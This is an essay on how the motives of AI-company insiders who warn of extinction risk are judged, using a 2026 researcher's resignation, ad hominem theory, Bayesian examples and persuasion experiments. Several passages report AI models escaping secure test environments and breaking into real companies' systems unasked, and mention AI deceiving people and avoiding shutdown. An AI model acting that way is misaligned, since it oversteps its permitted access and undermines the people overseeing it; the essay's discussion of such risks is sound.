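# How the motives of AI insiders who warn of danger are judged, and whether motive should count

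## Warnings from inside AI companies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, and explained why in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage at which a model is trained on very large amounts of text, images and code before engineers adapt it to particular tasks. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence usually means an AI system far more capable than any human, and a self-improving one would build better versions of itself. The posts drew more than 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

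An insider warning is a public statement of danger by someone who works, or recently worked, at the organisation concerned. More senior AI company insiders had said much the same before Coxon, but his warning set off an unusually loud argument about the person giving it. Politicians and former colleagues discussed what he said, while his critics focused on who he was, how long he had worked at Anthropic, who his friends were and what he stood to gain.

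### What Coxon claimed

IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reproduces most of the thread. Coxon wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it may kill everyone before the decade is over, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that many OpenAI staff have not taken in what is at stake. He said that staff at Anthropic do understand the stakes, but race to beat their rivals because they think no rival would behave as responsibly. He expected systems that could "hack anything" and acquire power and resources. He thought that slowing down might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and he urged researchers still at the companies to call for different conditions.

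In the interviews that followed, he was more specific about timing. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," he told CNN, adding that the worst present models could do was break into computer systems and damage infrastructure. He feared a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, and told the *Wall Street Journal* that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already".

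In an interview that Mills (2026) wrote up for Axios in *Scoop*, Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of the *Wall Street Journal* interview, adds that he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere. He had still concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down together. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, likewise reads the thread as saying that the safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, not that it was fake.

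Coxon based his accusation that "neither company is acting responsibly", at least at Anthropic, on the company's taking part in the race at all, not on any breach he had witnessed. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he also rejects the word "whistleblower", saying he gave away no company secrets and only repeated in public what AI researchers discuss among themselves.

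### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend. He replied to Coxon on X the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Like Coxon, he added that current models are not an extinction threat.

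*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) also describes a thread that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted in a personal capacity. Marks said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In his account, companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. He pointed to recent cases in which models from more than one developer had broken out of secure test environments and into the systems of real companies without being asked to.

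Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg counts him as a third Anthropic researcher, but according to Hindustan Times, Benton had already left the company when he spoke, having moved in late August to METR, an AI research organisation. He knew Anthropic well, but the newspaper also reports that he and Coxon had once been on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

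Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that this agreement had limits, since Amodei had written in an essay published a day earlier that pacing AI development does not mean halting the training of models, whereas Coxon had floated a ban. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, praised Coxon's courage and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible.

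Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate covering ten years, while Coxon's sentence about what AI builders believe runs only to the end of the decade, a little over four years away. Estimates of that size also come from outside the leading companies. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. People who work close to the same systems can also give very different estimates. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 per cent unless there is regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

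Lichtenberg refers to the "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for when a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep repeating it. This can happen to true claims as readily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't strengthen or weaken the case.

### The dispute over his time at Anthropic

Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months, which would mean he arrived in about early May. His critics say he had been there for less than two. One of them, Jordan Schachtel, wrote on X that he had evidence of a shorter stay, and pointed to a photograph of Coxon that he had traced to ICML, a machine-learning conference, on 8 July 2026. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), an article on a conservative American site, printed Schachtel's claim and wrote that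 "by most accounts" Coxon had spent less than two months there.

Other writers disagree about how long Coxon had worked at the lab. Paddo, a blogger, cites the Daily Caller for a July start but in the same passage says Coxon had been there four months. Both cannot be right, because anyone who joined in July had worked there for at most ten weeks by 8 September. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who disagrees with Coxon's views, gives the reported range as six weeks to four months (Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*). Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* gives "a matter of months". The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, overstates his time by giving him three years "at the lab", when the three years cover both companies.

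Coxon knows when he started work, but he also has a reason to prefer the longer figure for his time at Anthropic. A photograph of him at a conference is evidence about his contract only if it shows whom he was working for at the time. On either account he had spent more than two years at OpenAI, so the dispute affects only what he could have learned at Anthropic. Free Press Journal reports that he moved from training models there to research on making them safer just a week before he resigned.

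### Earlier warnings

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks, and put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. In May 2024, the safety researcher Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left the same month amid disputes over how much priority safety should have. Unlike most of what Coxon wrote, Leike's statement was an insider's complaint about how one company had already set its priorities, so other employees could confirm or deny it.

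Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until February 2026, when he resigned, in part to write poetry, and published the letter he had sent to his colleagues. The letter listed work he was proud of, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes him as saying that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said the world was in peril from a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. Readers had trouble telling exactly what he was warning about, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* mocked the letter for its vagueness.

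Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, from the same week, reports another departure from OpenAI on ethical grounds and a post by an OpenAI employee, Hieu Pham, who said that he finally felt the "existential threat" of AI. It also reports that most people at these companies remained confident that they could steer the technology without great damage to society. Their confidence is in tension with Coxon's picture of general private dread but doesn't contradict it, since a person can think that AI could kill everyone and still think it probably will not.

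The largest of these statements came in July 2026, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. Employees across the leading AI companies signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Lichtenberg puts the number at more than 1,100 and Nolan, a day earlier, at more than 1,300. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* names among the signers Amodei and his fellow Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signers asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They argued that industry, government and society might need the option of buying time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, and that competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. Their request was more modest than Coxon's because they asked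 only for the means to slow down if necessary. Several of them were in charge of the work that would be slowed.

### Disclosure, forecast, sincerity, accuracy and access

A disclosure reports a fact that the insider has observed and that others could in principle check. Coxon told WIRED that he had heard the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time" inside Anthropic and was quoting his colleagues literally. Anyone with the power to question Anthropic's staff or read their messages could find out whether they talk that way. He also cited the incident in which OpenAI agents broke into outside infrastructure, but that was not a disclosure because OpenAI had already announced it.

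No document can yet confirm forecasts such as "These will soon be superhuman systems" or Coxon's remark that things could be out of control by the end of next year. Because Coxon said only "could", that forecast will be hard to judge even afterwards, since an uneventful 2027 would not show that the danger had been imaginary.

In his best-known sentence, Coxon says that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That they believe this is a disclosure, but the belief itself is a forecast. Hubinger and Marks could vouch for the disclosure from their own knowledge of the company, but on the forecast they could only add forecasts of their own. "Neither company is acting responsibly" is a verdict, which depends on a standard of responsible conduct as well as on facts, so a listener may accept every fact Coxon reports and still reject it.

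Sincerity means that the speaker believes what they say. Coxon claims sincerity on behalf of the whole field by saying "This is not a marketing stunt". Accuracy means that what the speaker says is true or, for a forecast, well calibrated. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10 per cent chance, about one in ten of them happen. A speaker can have either quality without the other.

A speaker's access is what their position allowed them to see. Coxon said he "spent the last three years doing pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic." Townhall's objection that he spoke with the confidence of someone "deep in the executive suite" is about his access. How much access a person needs depends on the claim. A few weeks in an office are enough to learn how colleagues talk but not to show that a company doesn't cut corners, so Coxon's remark that he had seen no corner-cutting at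 Anthropic is weak evidence in the company's favour. Nobody at any company can observe how a superintelligent system would behave, because none exists yet.

### Explanations from motive

Motive attribution means explaining a statement by what the speaker wants or believes rather than by what the speaker saw. Most of these explanations involve money, and at AI companies much of that money is equity, or ownership in the company. Employees own the shares they are promised only once the shares vest, after a set period of work, and Coxon left Anthropic before any of his vested.

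Critics of insider warnings have four main explanations to offer in place of the simple one, that the speaker saw something alarming and believes what they say:

- Ideology: the speaker held the belief before taking the job, often through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation, and saw the company through it.
- Grievance: the speaker has fallen out with the employer and wants to hurt it.
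- Commercial interest: talk of danger makes the product look powerful, or brings in rules that suit the companies already in the lead.
- A planted agent: someone outside the company placed or directed the speaker there in order to produce the warning.

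## When a speaker's motive bears on what they say

Whether any of these four explanations weakens a warning depends on whether the speaker is giving an argument or testimony. In an argument, the speaker gives reasons for a conclusion, and anyone can check whether the reasons are true and whether the conclusion follows from them. The speaker's motive doesn't affect the result of that check. Testimony is a statement that listeners can't check for themselves, so they have to decide whether to trust the speaker, and the speaker's motive is relevant to that decision.

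### Argument and testimony

*Is there a Case for Ad Hominem Arguments?* (1984), a short reply to the philosopher Lawrence Hinman, illustrates the difference with a spokesperson who opposes nuclear power. The spokesperson cites one study that found nuclear plants more dangerous than coal-fired ones and another that found coal alone could meet the country's energy needs, and concludes that nobody should build more nuclear plants. The spokesperson may well be biased, but a listener can't judge from that what the two studies show and has to read them. If the spokesperson instead asks people to accept the conclusion on an expert's word, bias does matter, and the paper treats this as common ground.

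Hinman argued that a listener who can't check the premises has to judge the reliability of the person presenting them. The reply is that such a listener can't say whether the argument is sound. That is logically correct but hard to follow in practice, because people with no time to read the studies still have to form a view about power plants. If they rely on the spokesperson's summary, they are taking the spokesperson's word for what the studies found, so that part of the argument has become testimony.

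Coxon's warning mixes argument and testimony. His claim that a company under pressure to race will end up cutting corners is an argument about competition, and an economist who has never heard of him could assess it. But when he says that executives admit to fear in private, outsiders have only his word and that of his colleagues. His forecast that things could be out of control by the end of next year is an argument to the extent that he gives reasons for it, and expert testimony to the extent that he asks people to trust his judgement as someone who has trained these models.

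A motive also bears indirectly on arguments. An arguer with something to gain can choose which studies to mention, and a listener who checks only those won't find the ones that contradict them. So a motive is a good reason to look for missing evidence, though it gives no reason to think the evidence presented is false.

### Attacks on the arguer

An ad hominem argument attacks a person instead of answering the person's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* defines the circumstantial version as an allegation that self-interest, rather than good evidence, supports the other side's position. In the entry's example, industrialists conduct studies and find that pollution from their own factories is within the law. Critics may reject the studies as self-serving, but the studies could be sound.

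The philosopher Douglas Walton uses "circumstantial" more narrowly. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010), he requires the critic to point to a conflict between what people argue and how they live, as when a child tells a parent who smokes that the parent has no business advising against smoking. In an earlier paper, *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!* (1993), Krabbe and Walton gave accusations of self-interest a separate name, the "bias type", and observed that they are in one respect the opposite, since a biased speaker's conduct fits the argument suspiciously well instead of conflicting with it. Most charges against AI insiders are of the bias type.

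Walton does not think such attacks are always fallacies. Lawyers attack the credibility of witnesses in cross-examination, and they are right to, because the court relies on witnesses to tell the truth. For attacks on character, he suggests asking how good the evidence for the accusation is, whether character matters to the discussion, and what the critic concludes from the accusation. Giving a speaker less credit can be reasonable, but rejecting the claim outright, even where other evidence supports it, is a mistake.

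Krabbe and Walton discuss the case of Wilma, who argues that reports about acid rain exaggerate the problem. Bob points out that she sits on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think Bob's point is useful, especially if Wilma had not disclosed her seat, because it shifts the burden onto her to respond, even though it doesn't refute her. She might respond that an independent agency recently reached the same conclusion, and a fair discussion has to leave her room to say so.

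If Wilma had instead called acid rain a serious problem, Bob could have asked why she helps to run a coal company. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, and AI insiders face a version of it. Hubinger says that AI could kill everyone and still works at Anthropic, so a critic can ask why he helps to build it. Coxon resigned, and critics asked what he stood to gain. If someone at an AI company says there is no danger, critics can say they are defending their own salary. Because critics can make a personal attack whatever an insider says, a listener learns very little from the fact that they have made one.

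Some philosophers think people rarely commit the ad hominem fallacy that textbooks describe. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock defines a fallacy as a reasoning error that is common in real arguments and tends to deceive. He examines real accusations of bias and doesn't find people claiming that the bias proves their opponent wrong. For example, Howard Barker, a Canadian government scientist, told an audience in 2005 that nearly all criticism of climate predictions had backers with much to lose from a change of policy. Hitchcock later wrote to him, suggesting that such remarks are usually meant as a warning to examine the opponent's case carefully. Barker replied that this was exactly his point. His reply is weaker evidence because Hitchcock had suggested the interpretation, and Barker's first answer, on the day of the talk, was instead that the critics were not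 motivated by a scientific interest in the truth.

Even if Hitchcock is right about what accusers mean, their audiences may think they are claiming more. Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, argues that people automatically judge whoever is informing them, and that this judgement feels like one about the subject itself. An attack on Coxon's friendships could therefore change what people think about AI even if the attacker claimed only that he was biased. Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, adds that unconscious bias can make such an attack seem effective even when people recognise that it is irrelevant. Aikin also argues that onlookers learn from the attack what treatment to expect if they take the same side. At AI companies, those onlookers include other employees deciding whether to speak.

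### Where a belief came from

A related mistake is the genetic fallacy, judging a belief solely by its origin. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives the example of passive smoking. Researchers in Nazi Germany coined a term for it and found that it harmed bystanders, and the tobacco industry publicized this history when Western countries later considered smoking bans. The Nazi regime's crimes are not evidence about whether passive smoking is harmful.

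C. S. Lewis called a common form of this reasoning "Bulverism" in a 1941 essay, which Futility Closet (2023) excerpts. It means assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be so silly. The name comes from Ezekiel Bulver, an imaginary man who at age five heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy concluded that nobody needs to refute an opponent if they can explain the opponent's error instead. Lewis held that "you must show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why". He wrote later in the essay that Bulverism tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons" while we have reasons and not causes, a line that a reader quotes under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017).

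Lewis also imagined doing his accounts and concluding that he had a large balance at the bank. Someone who wonders whether this is wishful thinking has to work through the sum, because studying his psychology won't answer the question. The example is persuasive because the figures are available to check. A listener who can't see the accounts, and must decide whether to lend Lewis money on his word, has good reason to ask whether he tends to be hopeful about his finances. Listeners are in the same position with much of what insiders report about AI companies, because the messages and test results that would settle it are on the companies' own computers.

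The essay *The Genetic Fallacy* takes the other side and suggests that a belief's reliability depends on its causes. It argues that people trust a move that the chess computer Deep Blue recommends because they understand how the program searches through possible games, even though they can't evaluate all those games themselves.

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains how both views can be right. If a belief came from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight, that is good evidence that the belief is true. Knowing that a belief came from an unreliable process is much less useful. A magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time, so the fact that someone consulted one doesn't show that they are wrong. We can infer from a belief's origin that it is probably false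 only if the process is "anti-reliable", meaning that it produces false beliefs more often than true ones. Klement thinks such processes are rare, and his examples include teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

He applies the point to praise as well as blame. If a politician adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents would not otherwise elect her, her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the position instead cost her campaign contributions, people might admire her courage, but the loss would not make the position right.

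Klement also thinks it is fair to explain a belief away when the argument for it is that its truth best explains why people hold it. For example, someone might argue that there must be something to fear from AI because so many of the people who build it are afraid of it. A critic can answer that these people read the same books and belong to the same circles, which might explain their fear equally well. If that explanation is better, the argument fails. This removes one reason to think AI is dangerous, but it is not evidence that AI is safe.

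### How much a motive should count

Deciding how much to discount testimony is a problem in probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to measure the strength of everyday arguments, including those that textbooks list as fallacies. On their account, arguments of the same type can be strong or weak depending on the probabilities involved. These probabilities are degrees of belief, so they can differ from one listener to another.

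The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. For a warning, the rule is:

P(danger | warning) / P(no danger | warning) = P(danger) / P(no danger) × P(warning | danger) / P(warning | no danger)

The vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is the odds of danger after the listener hears the warning, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not.

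Suppose a listener thinks, before hearing any warning, that there is a 10 per cent chance a company is building something it can't control. Three kinds of employee might warn about it. An ordinary employee would probably notice a real danger but might not speak up, and would occasionally raise a false alarm. A committed believer in AI risk expected danger before joining and will very likely warn whether or not the danger is real. The third employee has strong reasons to keep quiet, such as money or a career to lose, and seldom warns. The numbers in the table are invented.

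| Who warns | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | about 36% |
| Committed believer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | about 11% |
| Employee with strong reasons for silence | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 | about 69% |

Counting imaginary companies gives the same results. Out of 1,000 companies, 100 are dangerous and 900 are not. If each has one ordinary employee, 50 employees warn about a real danger and 90 raise a false alarm, so 50 of the 140 warnings, or about 36 per cent, are correct. Committed believers at the same companies would give 90 correct warnings and 720 false ones. Employees with reasons for silence would miss 80 of the 100 dangerous companies, but they would give 20 correct warnings and only 9 false ones.

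Strong belief weakens the believer's warning only through those 720 false alarms. If a believer warned just as readily about real dangers but raised a false alarm in only one safe case in ten, the warning would have a likelihood ratio of 9. It would raise the listener's estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to 50, more than the ordinary employee's warning would. A critic who discounts a warning because of the speaker's ideology therefore has to show that the speaker would probably have given it even if there were no danger.

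In the same way, reluctance makes a warning stronger evidence only if it suppresses false alarms more than true ones. The reluctant employee in the table is 40% as likely as the ordinary one to report a real danger, but only 10% as likely to report an imaginary one. If fear of the consequences had cut both by the same factor, the ratio would have stayed at 5. A speaker with every reason to keep quiet can still raise a false alarm through an honest error of judgement.

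As the believer's false alarms become more frequent, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. At 1 the warning carries no information, and the listener's estimate of the probability of danger stays at 10 per cent. It should drop below that only if the speaker is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is, which would make the speaker anti-reliable in Klement's sense. Wanting to warn people doesn't normally have that effect. So a listener who hears a committed believer predict disaster may reasonably ignore the warning, but has no reason to feel safer because of it.

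The believer's silence would be more informative. In the example, believers fail to warn at 10 of the dangerous companies and 180 of the safe ones, so a believer's silence lowers the probability of danger from 10 per cent to about 5. Silence from the employee with a lot to lose lowers it only to about 8.

It is hard to know which numbers to use. A fire brigade can count its false alarms, but nobody has a record of companies that did and did not build uncontrollable AI. A listener can check whether the speaker has raised alarms before that came to nothing, or said the same things before taking the job. Even this evidence is open to dispute, because someone who is already sure that AI is safe will count every past warning as a false alarm. Assigning a believer a figure of 0.8 only because one dislikes the belief is still Bulverism. The numbers are easier to estimate for disclosures than for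 forecasts, because outsiders may already have checked the speaker's earlier disclosures.

### If everyone has a motive

The same test applies to people who deny the danger. Suppose an executive whose wealth depends on the company would call its work safe 95 per cent of the time if it were safe and 90 per cent of the time if it were dangerous. A listener who put the chance of danger at 10 per cent should lower it only to about 9.5 per cent after hearing the executive's reassurance. Jensen Huang, who called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, runs a company that sells chips to AI developers. That doesn't make him wrong, and any reasons he gives should be judged on their merits, but his word alone should not reassure anyone much unless he would probably have said something different if he had seen a danger.

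Motives would cancel out only if they distorted what each speaker said to the same degree. All three employees in the table have motives of some kind, but their warnings deserve very different amounts of weight. Some people overlook this when they argue that a listener might as well ignore motives if the person warning wants attention and the person reassuring wants profits.

If the two people speak independently, the listener can combine the executive's reassurance with either kind of warning by multiplying the likelihood ratios. When an ordinary employee warns and the executive reassures, the probability of danger is about 34 per cent, hardly lower than with the warning alone. If the warning comes from the committed believer instead, the probability is just under 11 per cent, close to where the listener began. The objection is nearly right in that second case, because the believer and the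 executive would each have said much the same thing whatever the truth was, so the listener has to look at their arguments instead.

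## How listeners judge motives in experiments

Since at least the early 1950s, psychologists have studied how people use information about a speaker's motives. In most of their experiments, different groups receive the same message but different descriptions of the speaker. If the groups end up believing different things, the descriptions must be the reason. The results show how people treat motives in practice, which is not always how they should under the rules of probability.

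### Discounting and suspicion

The psychologist Harold Kelley described two principles that people follow when they explain behaviour. The first, discounting, is that people give a cause less weight when another plausible cause is present. If an employee who is suing her company calls its product dangerous, listeners who know about the lawsuit have a second explanation for what she said, so they take it as weaker evidence of danger. The second, augmentation, is that people give a cause more weight when the person acted despite pressure not to. Listeners take the same employee's warning more seriously if she would lose a promotion by speaking.

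People often make too little allowance for outside pressure when they judge whether someone means what they say. In an experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, participants read essays by writers who had no choice about which side to defend, and still tended to think the writers believed what they had written. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) list more than a dozen later experiments that found the same bias in various social situations.

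Steven Fein, James Hilton and Dale Miller showed in 1990 that suspicion of a hidden motive weakens the bias towards taking behaviour at face value. In the first of their three studies, some participants learned that a person had acted on instructions, while others had reason to suspect him of trying to ingratiate himself. In the second, the suspected motive was a wish to avoid an unwanted job. Participants who knew about the instructions still took the behaviour at face value, but the suspicious ones did not. The third study ruled out the explanation that suspicious people refuse to draw conclusions about anyone's character. *Suspicion and Dispositional Inference* (Hilton et al., 1993) adds that suspicious people think more actively about why someone acted.

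This difference might work in favour of AI companies. A spokesperson who reassures the public is plainly following instructions, and people tend to make too little allowance for that. An employee who resigns and issues a warning is under no such instructions, but a rumour about her motives could be enough to make listeners suspicious. Participants in these studies judged a person, though, and were not asked whether a claim about the world was true.

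### Knowledge bias and reporting bias

In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two ways a speaker's claims about the world can mislead. A speaker with a knowledge bias has a distorted or incomplete view of the facts, while one with a reporting bias may see them clearly but is unwilling to report them accurately.

In the experiment that Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, participants read about a small town whose main employer had to change how it disposed of its waste. Rapid changes could put the company in financial trouble, while gradual ones could permanently pollute the local river. Participants then received part of a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor. The speech always took the environmental side, but the researchers varied whether the lawyer's past tied him to industry or to environmental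 groups. They also varied whether he spoke to company workers or to a group of environmentalists and people whose businesses depended on tourism.

When the lawyer had environmental ties, participants thought he was sincere but believed his background had distorted his view of the facts. He persuaded them less than a lawyer with industrial ties who took the same position. When he was telling environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants thought he was insincere, and he was again unpersuasive.

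Critics who attribute a warning to the speaker's ideology are alleging a knowledge bias, while those who attribute it to commercial interest are usually alleging a reporting bias. Coxon's statement that "This is not a marketing stunt" addresses only the second charge. A listener can believe him, and believe his colleagues when they say they share his fears, and still think that all of them have a distorted view of AI.

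### Speaking against one's own interest

Speakers gain credibility when they argue against their own interests. In the classic experiment, by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966), a criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's summary. Wood cites it as one of nine studies, published between 1942 and 1976, in which audiences generally rated such speakers as more honest, sincere, expert and impartial, and found them more persuasive. She notes that the effect did not always appear, and that few researchers had measured what participants expected the speaker to say.

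Speakers may gain more by surprising an audience than they lose by saying what it expects. Wood reports that Koeske and Crano (1968) compared a speaker who took the expected position with one about whom listeners had no expectations. The predictable speaker was slightly less credible but just as persuasive.

An AI researcher who calls AI dangerous seems to be speaking against interest, much like the criminal. But that impression depends on what listeners expected the researcher to say. Coxon's warning surprises listeners who think of him as someone who trained models for a living, but not those who first hear that he had believed in AI risk for years. Critics can therefore weaken a warning without disputing any of it, by changing what the audience thinks the speaker would have said anyway.

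The theory assumes that when a speaker says something unexpected, listeners will conclude that the facts forced him to say it. Wood also suggested that this might fail if the message was too far from what listeners already believed, because they would not find that explanation plausible. Someone who finds human extinction by AI absurd may therefore keep looking for a hidden motive even when the speaker has given up a lot of money.

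### Attacks on motive and attacks on evidence

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, compared attacks on a scientist's motives directly with attacks on the evidence. They ran the experiment with 439 American college students and repeated it with 199 adults from an online panel. Each participant read 12 scientific claims, mixed in with 12 others that hid the purpose of the study. Six of the claims stood alone and six came with an attack. The researchers invented the claims or chose unfamiliar ones so that participants would not already have firm opinions about them.

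In one example, a Dr. Martinez claims that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some participants then read that his study had no control group of people who did not use the powder. Others read that he had been a paid consultant to the manufacturer for over eight years. The remaining attacks were that he had faked data, was sloppy, or had a degree from a university with low standards. Participants rated their attitude to the truth of the claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The table shows how many points of support the claims lost, on average, after each attack.

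| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Flaw in this study | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Sloppy researcher | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Degree from a weak university | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The first four attacks had moderate effects that did not differ reliably from one another, and the last two had no reliable effect. Participants reacted to a possible motive for bias about as strongly as to a flaw in the research. Faking data in the study at hand, which discredits both the researcher and the evidence, did no more damage than a flaw in the evidence alone. Barnes and colleagues suggest that once people have one reason for distrust, a second may reduce their trust little further.

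Participants couldn't look up any of the studies, so they were relying on testimony, and a payment is relevant to whether testimony can be trusted. They were therefore not necessarily overreacting to conflicts of interest. They may also have underreacted to the missing control group, since a study without one can't show that a powder prevents cancer, whoever paid for it. Barnes and colleagues think most participants understood such criticisms, because other research found that even adolescents can spot flaws of this kind.

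The size of the effect also doesn't suggest that participants took the payment as proof that a claim was false. One claim had an average rating of 3.03 when participants read it without an attack, on a scale where higher ratings are less favorable. A conflict of interest worsened students' ratings by an average of 0.59 points, which would move this claim to 3.62, just past the scale's midpoint of 3.5. That is close to undecided, a reasonable position for someone who ignores the researcher's word. The calculation is rough, since it uses a single claim and nobody measured what participants thought beforehand.

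Attacks on competence barely worked, so a critic who wants to discredit an AI insider might do better to talk about the insider's friends or money than about qualifications. Scientists may react differently, since Barnes and colleagues cite a study in which researchers' methods mattered much more to their credibility than who funded them. None of the six attacks concerned access, so we can't estimate from this experiment how much the dispute over Coxon's months at Anthropic damaged him.

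### How opponents explain each other

In these experiments the researchers supplied the motive, but in a public dispute people have to guess it, and they guess differently about friends and opponents. Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges reported in 2014 that each side in a conflict tends to attribute its own aggression to love for its own group and its opponents' aggression to hatred. They found this pattern, which psychologists call the motive attribution asymmetry, among Democrats and Republicans in the United States and among Israelis and Palestinians.

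In *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, Hughes and Stewart (2025) surveyed Republicans and Democrats in two studies, one of which followed people over time. Those who felt more threatened rated the other party more negatively, but rated their own party no differently. The researchers measured feelings of threat but did not create them, so the link doesn't prove that threat caused the harsher ratings.

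Hatred sometimes does explain how people treat a rival group. *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* describes experiments in which football fans and supporters of political parties could keep their money, help their own side or harm the other. Hatred of the other side played an important part in their choices, depending partly on how bitter the rivalry was.

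If the same asymmetry applies to AI, people who fear it will tend to think Coxon spoke out of concern for humanity, and people who want faster development will tend to think he wanted to damage the industry. Each group would then trust or discount him for a reason it had partly invented. Even listeners who give motives the right weight can reach the wrong conclusion if they are mistaken about what his motive was.

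### From the laboratory to a public dispute

Because these experiments assign participants at random, they can show that a statement about motive can change what people believe, but not how much it changes belief in a dispute that lasts for weeks. Participants in Barnes and colleagues' study read one accusation, stated as fact, and nobody answered it, whereas Coxon's critics and defenders argue about whether the accusations are true.

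People may also rely less on the source when the subject matters to them. Chaiken (1980) varied how likeable a speaker was and how many arguments the speaker gave. Listeners who expected to discuss the topic afterwards responded to the arguments, while less involved listeners responded to the speaker's likeability. This suggests that experiments about foot powder exaggerate the effect of motive on people who are seriously worried about AI. But people who care a lot about AI may still have to rely on the source if they can't judge the technical claims. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, just under half of Americans could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people, and even fewer could assess its ability to avoid being shut down.

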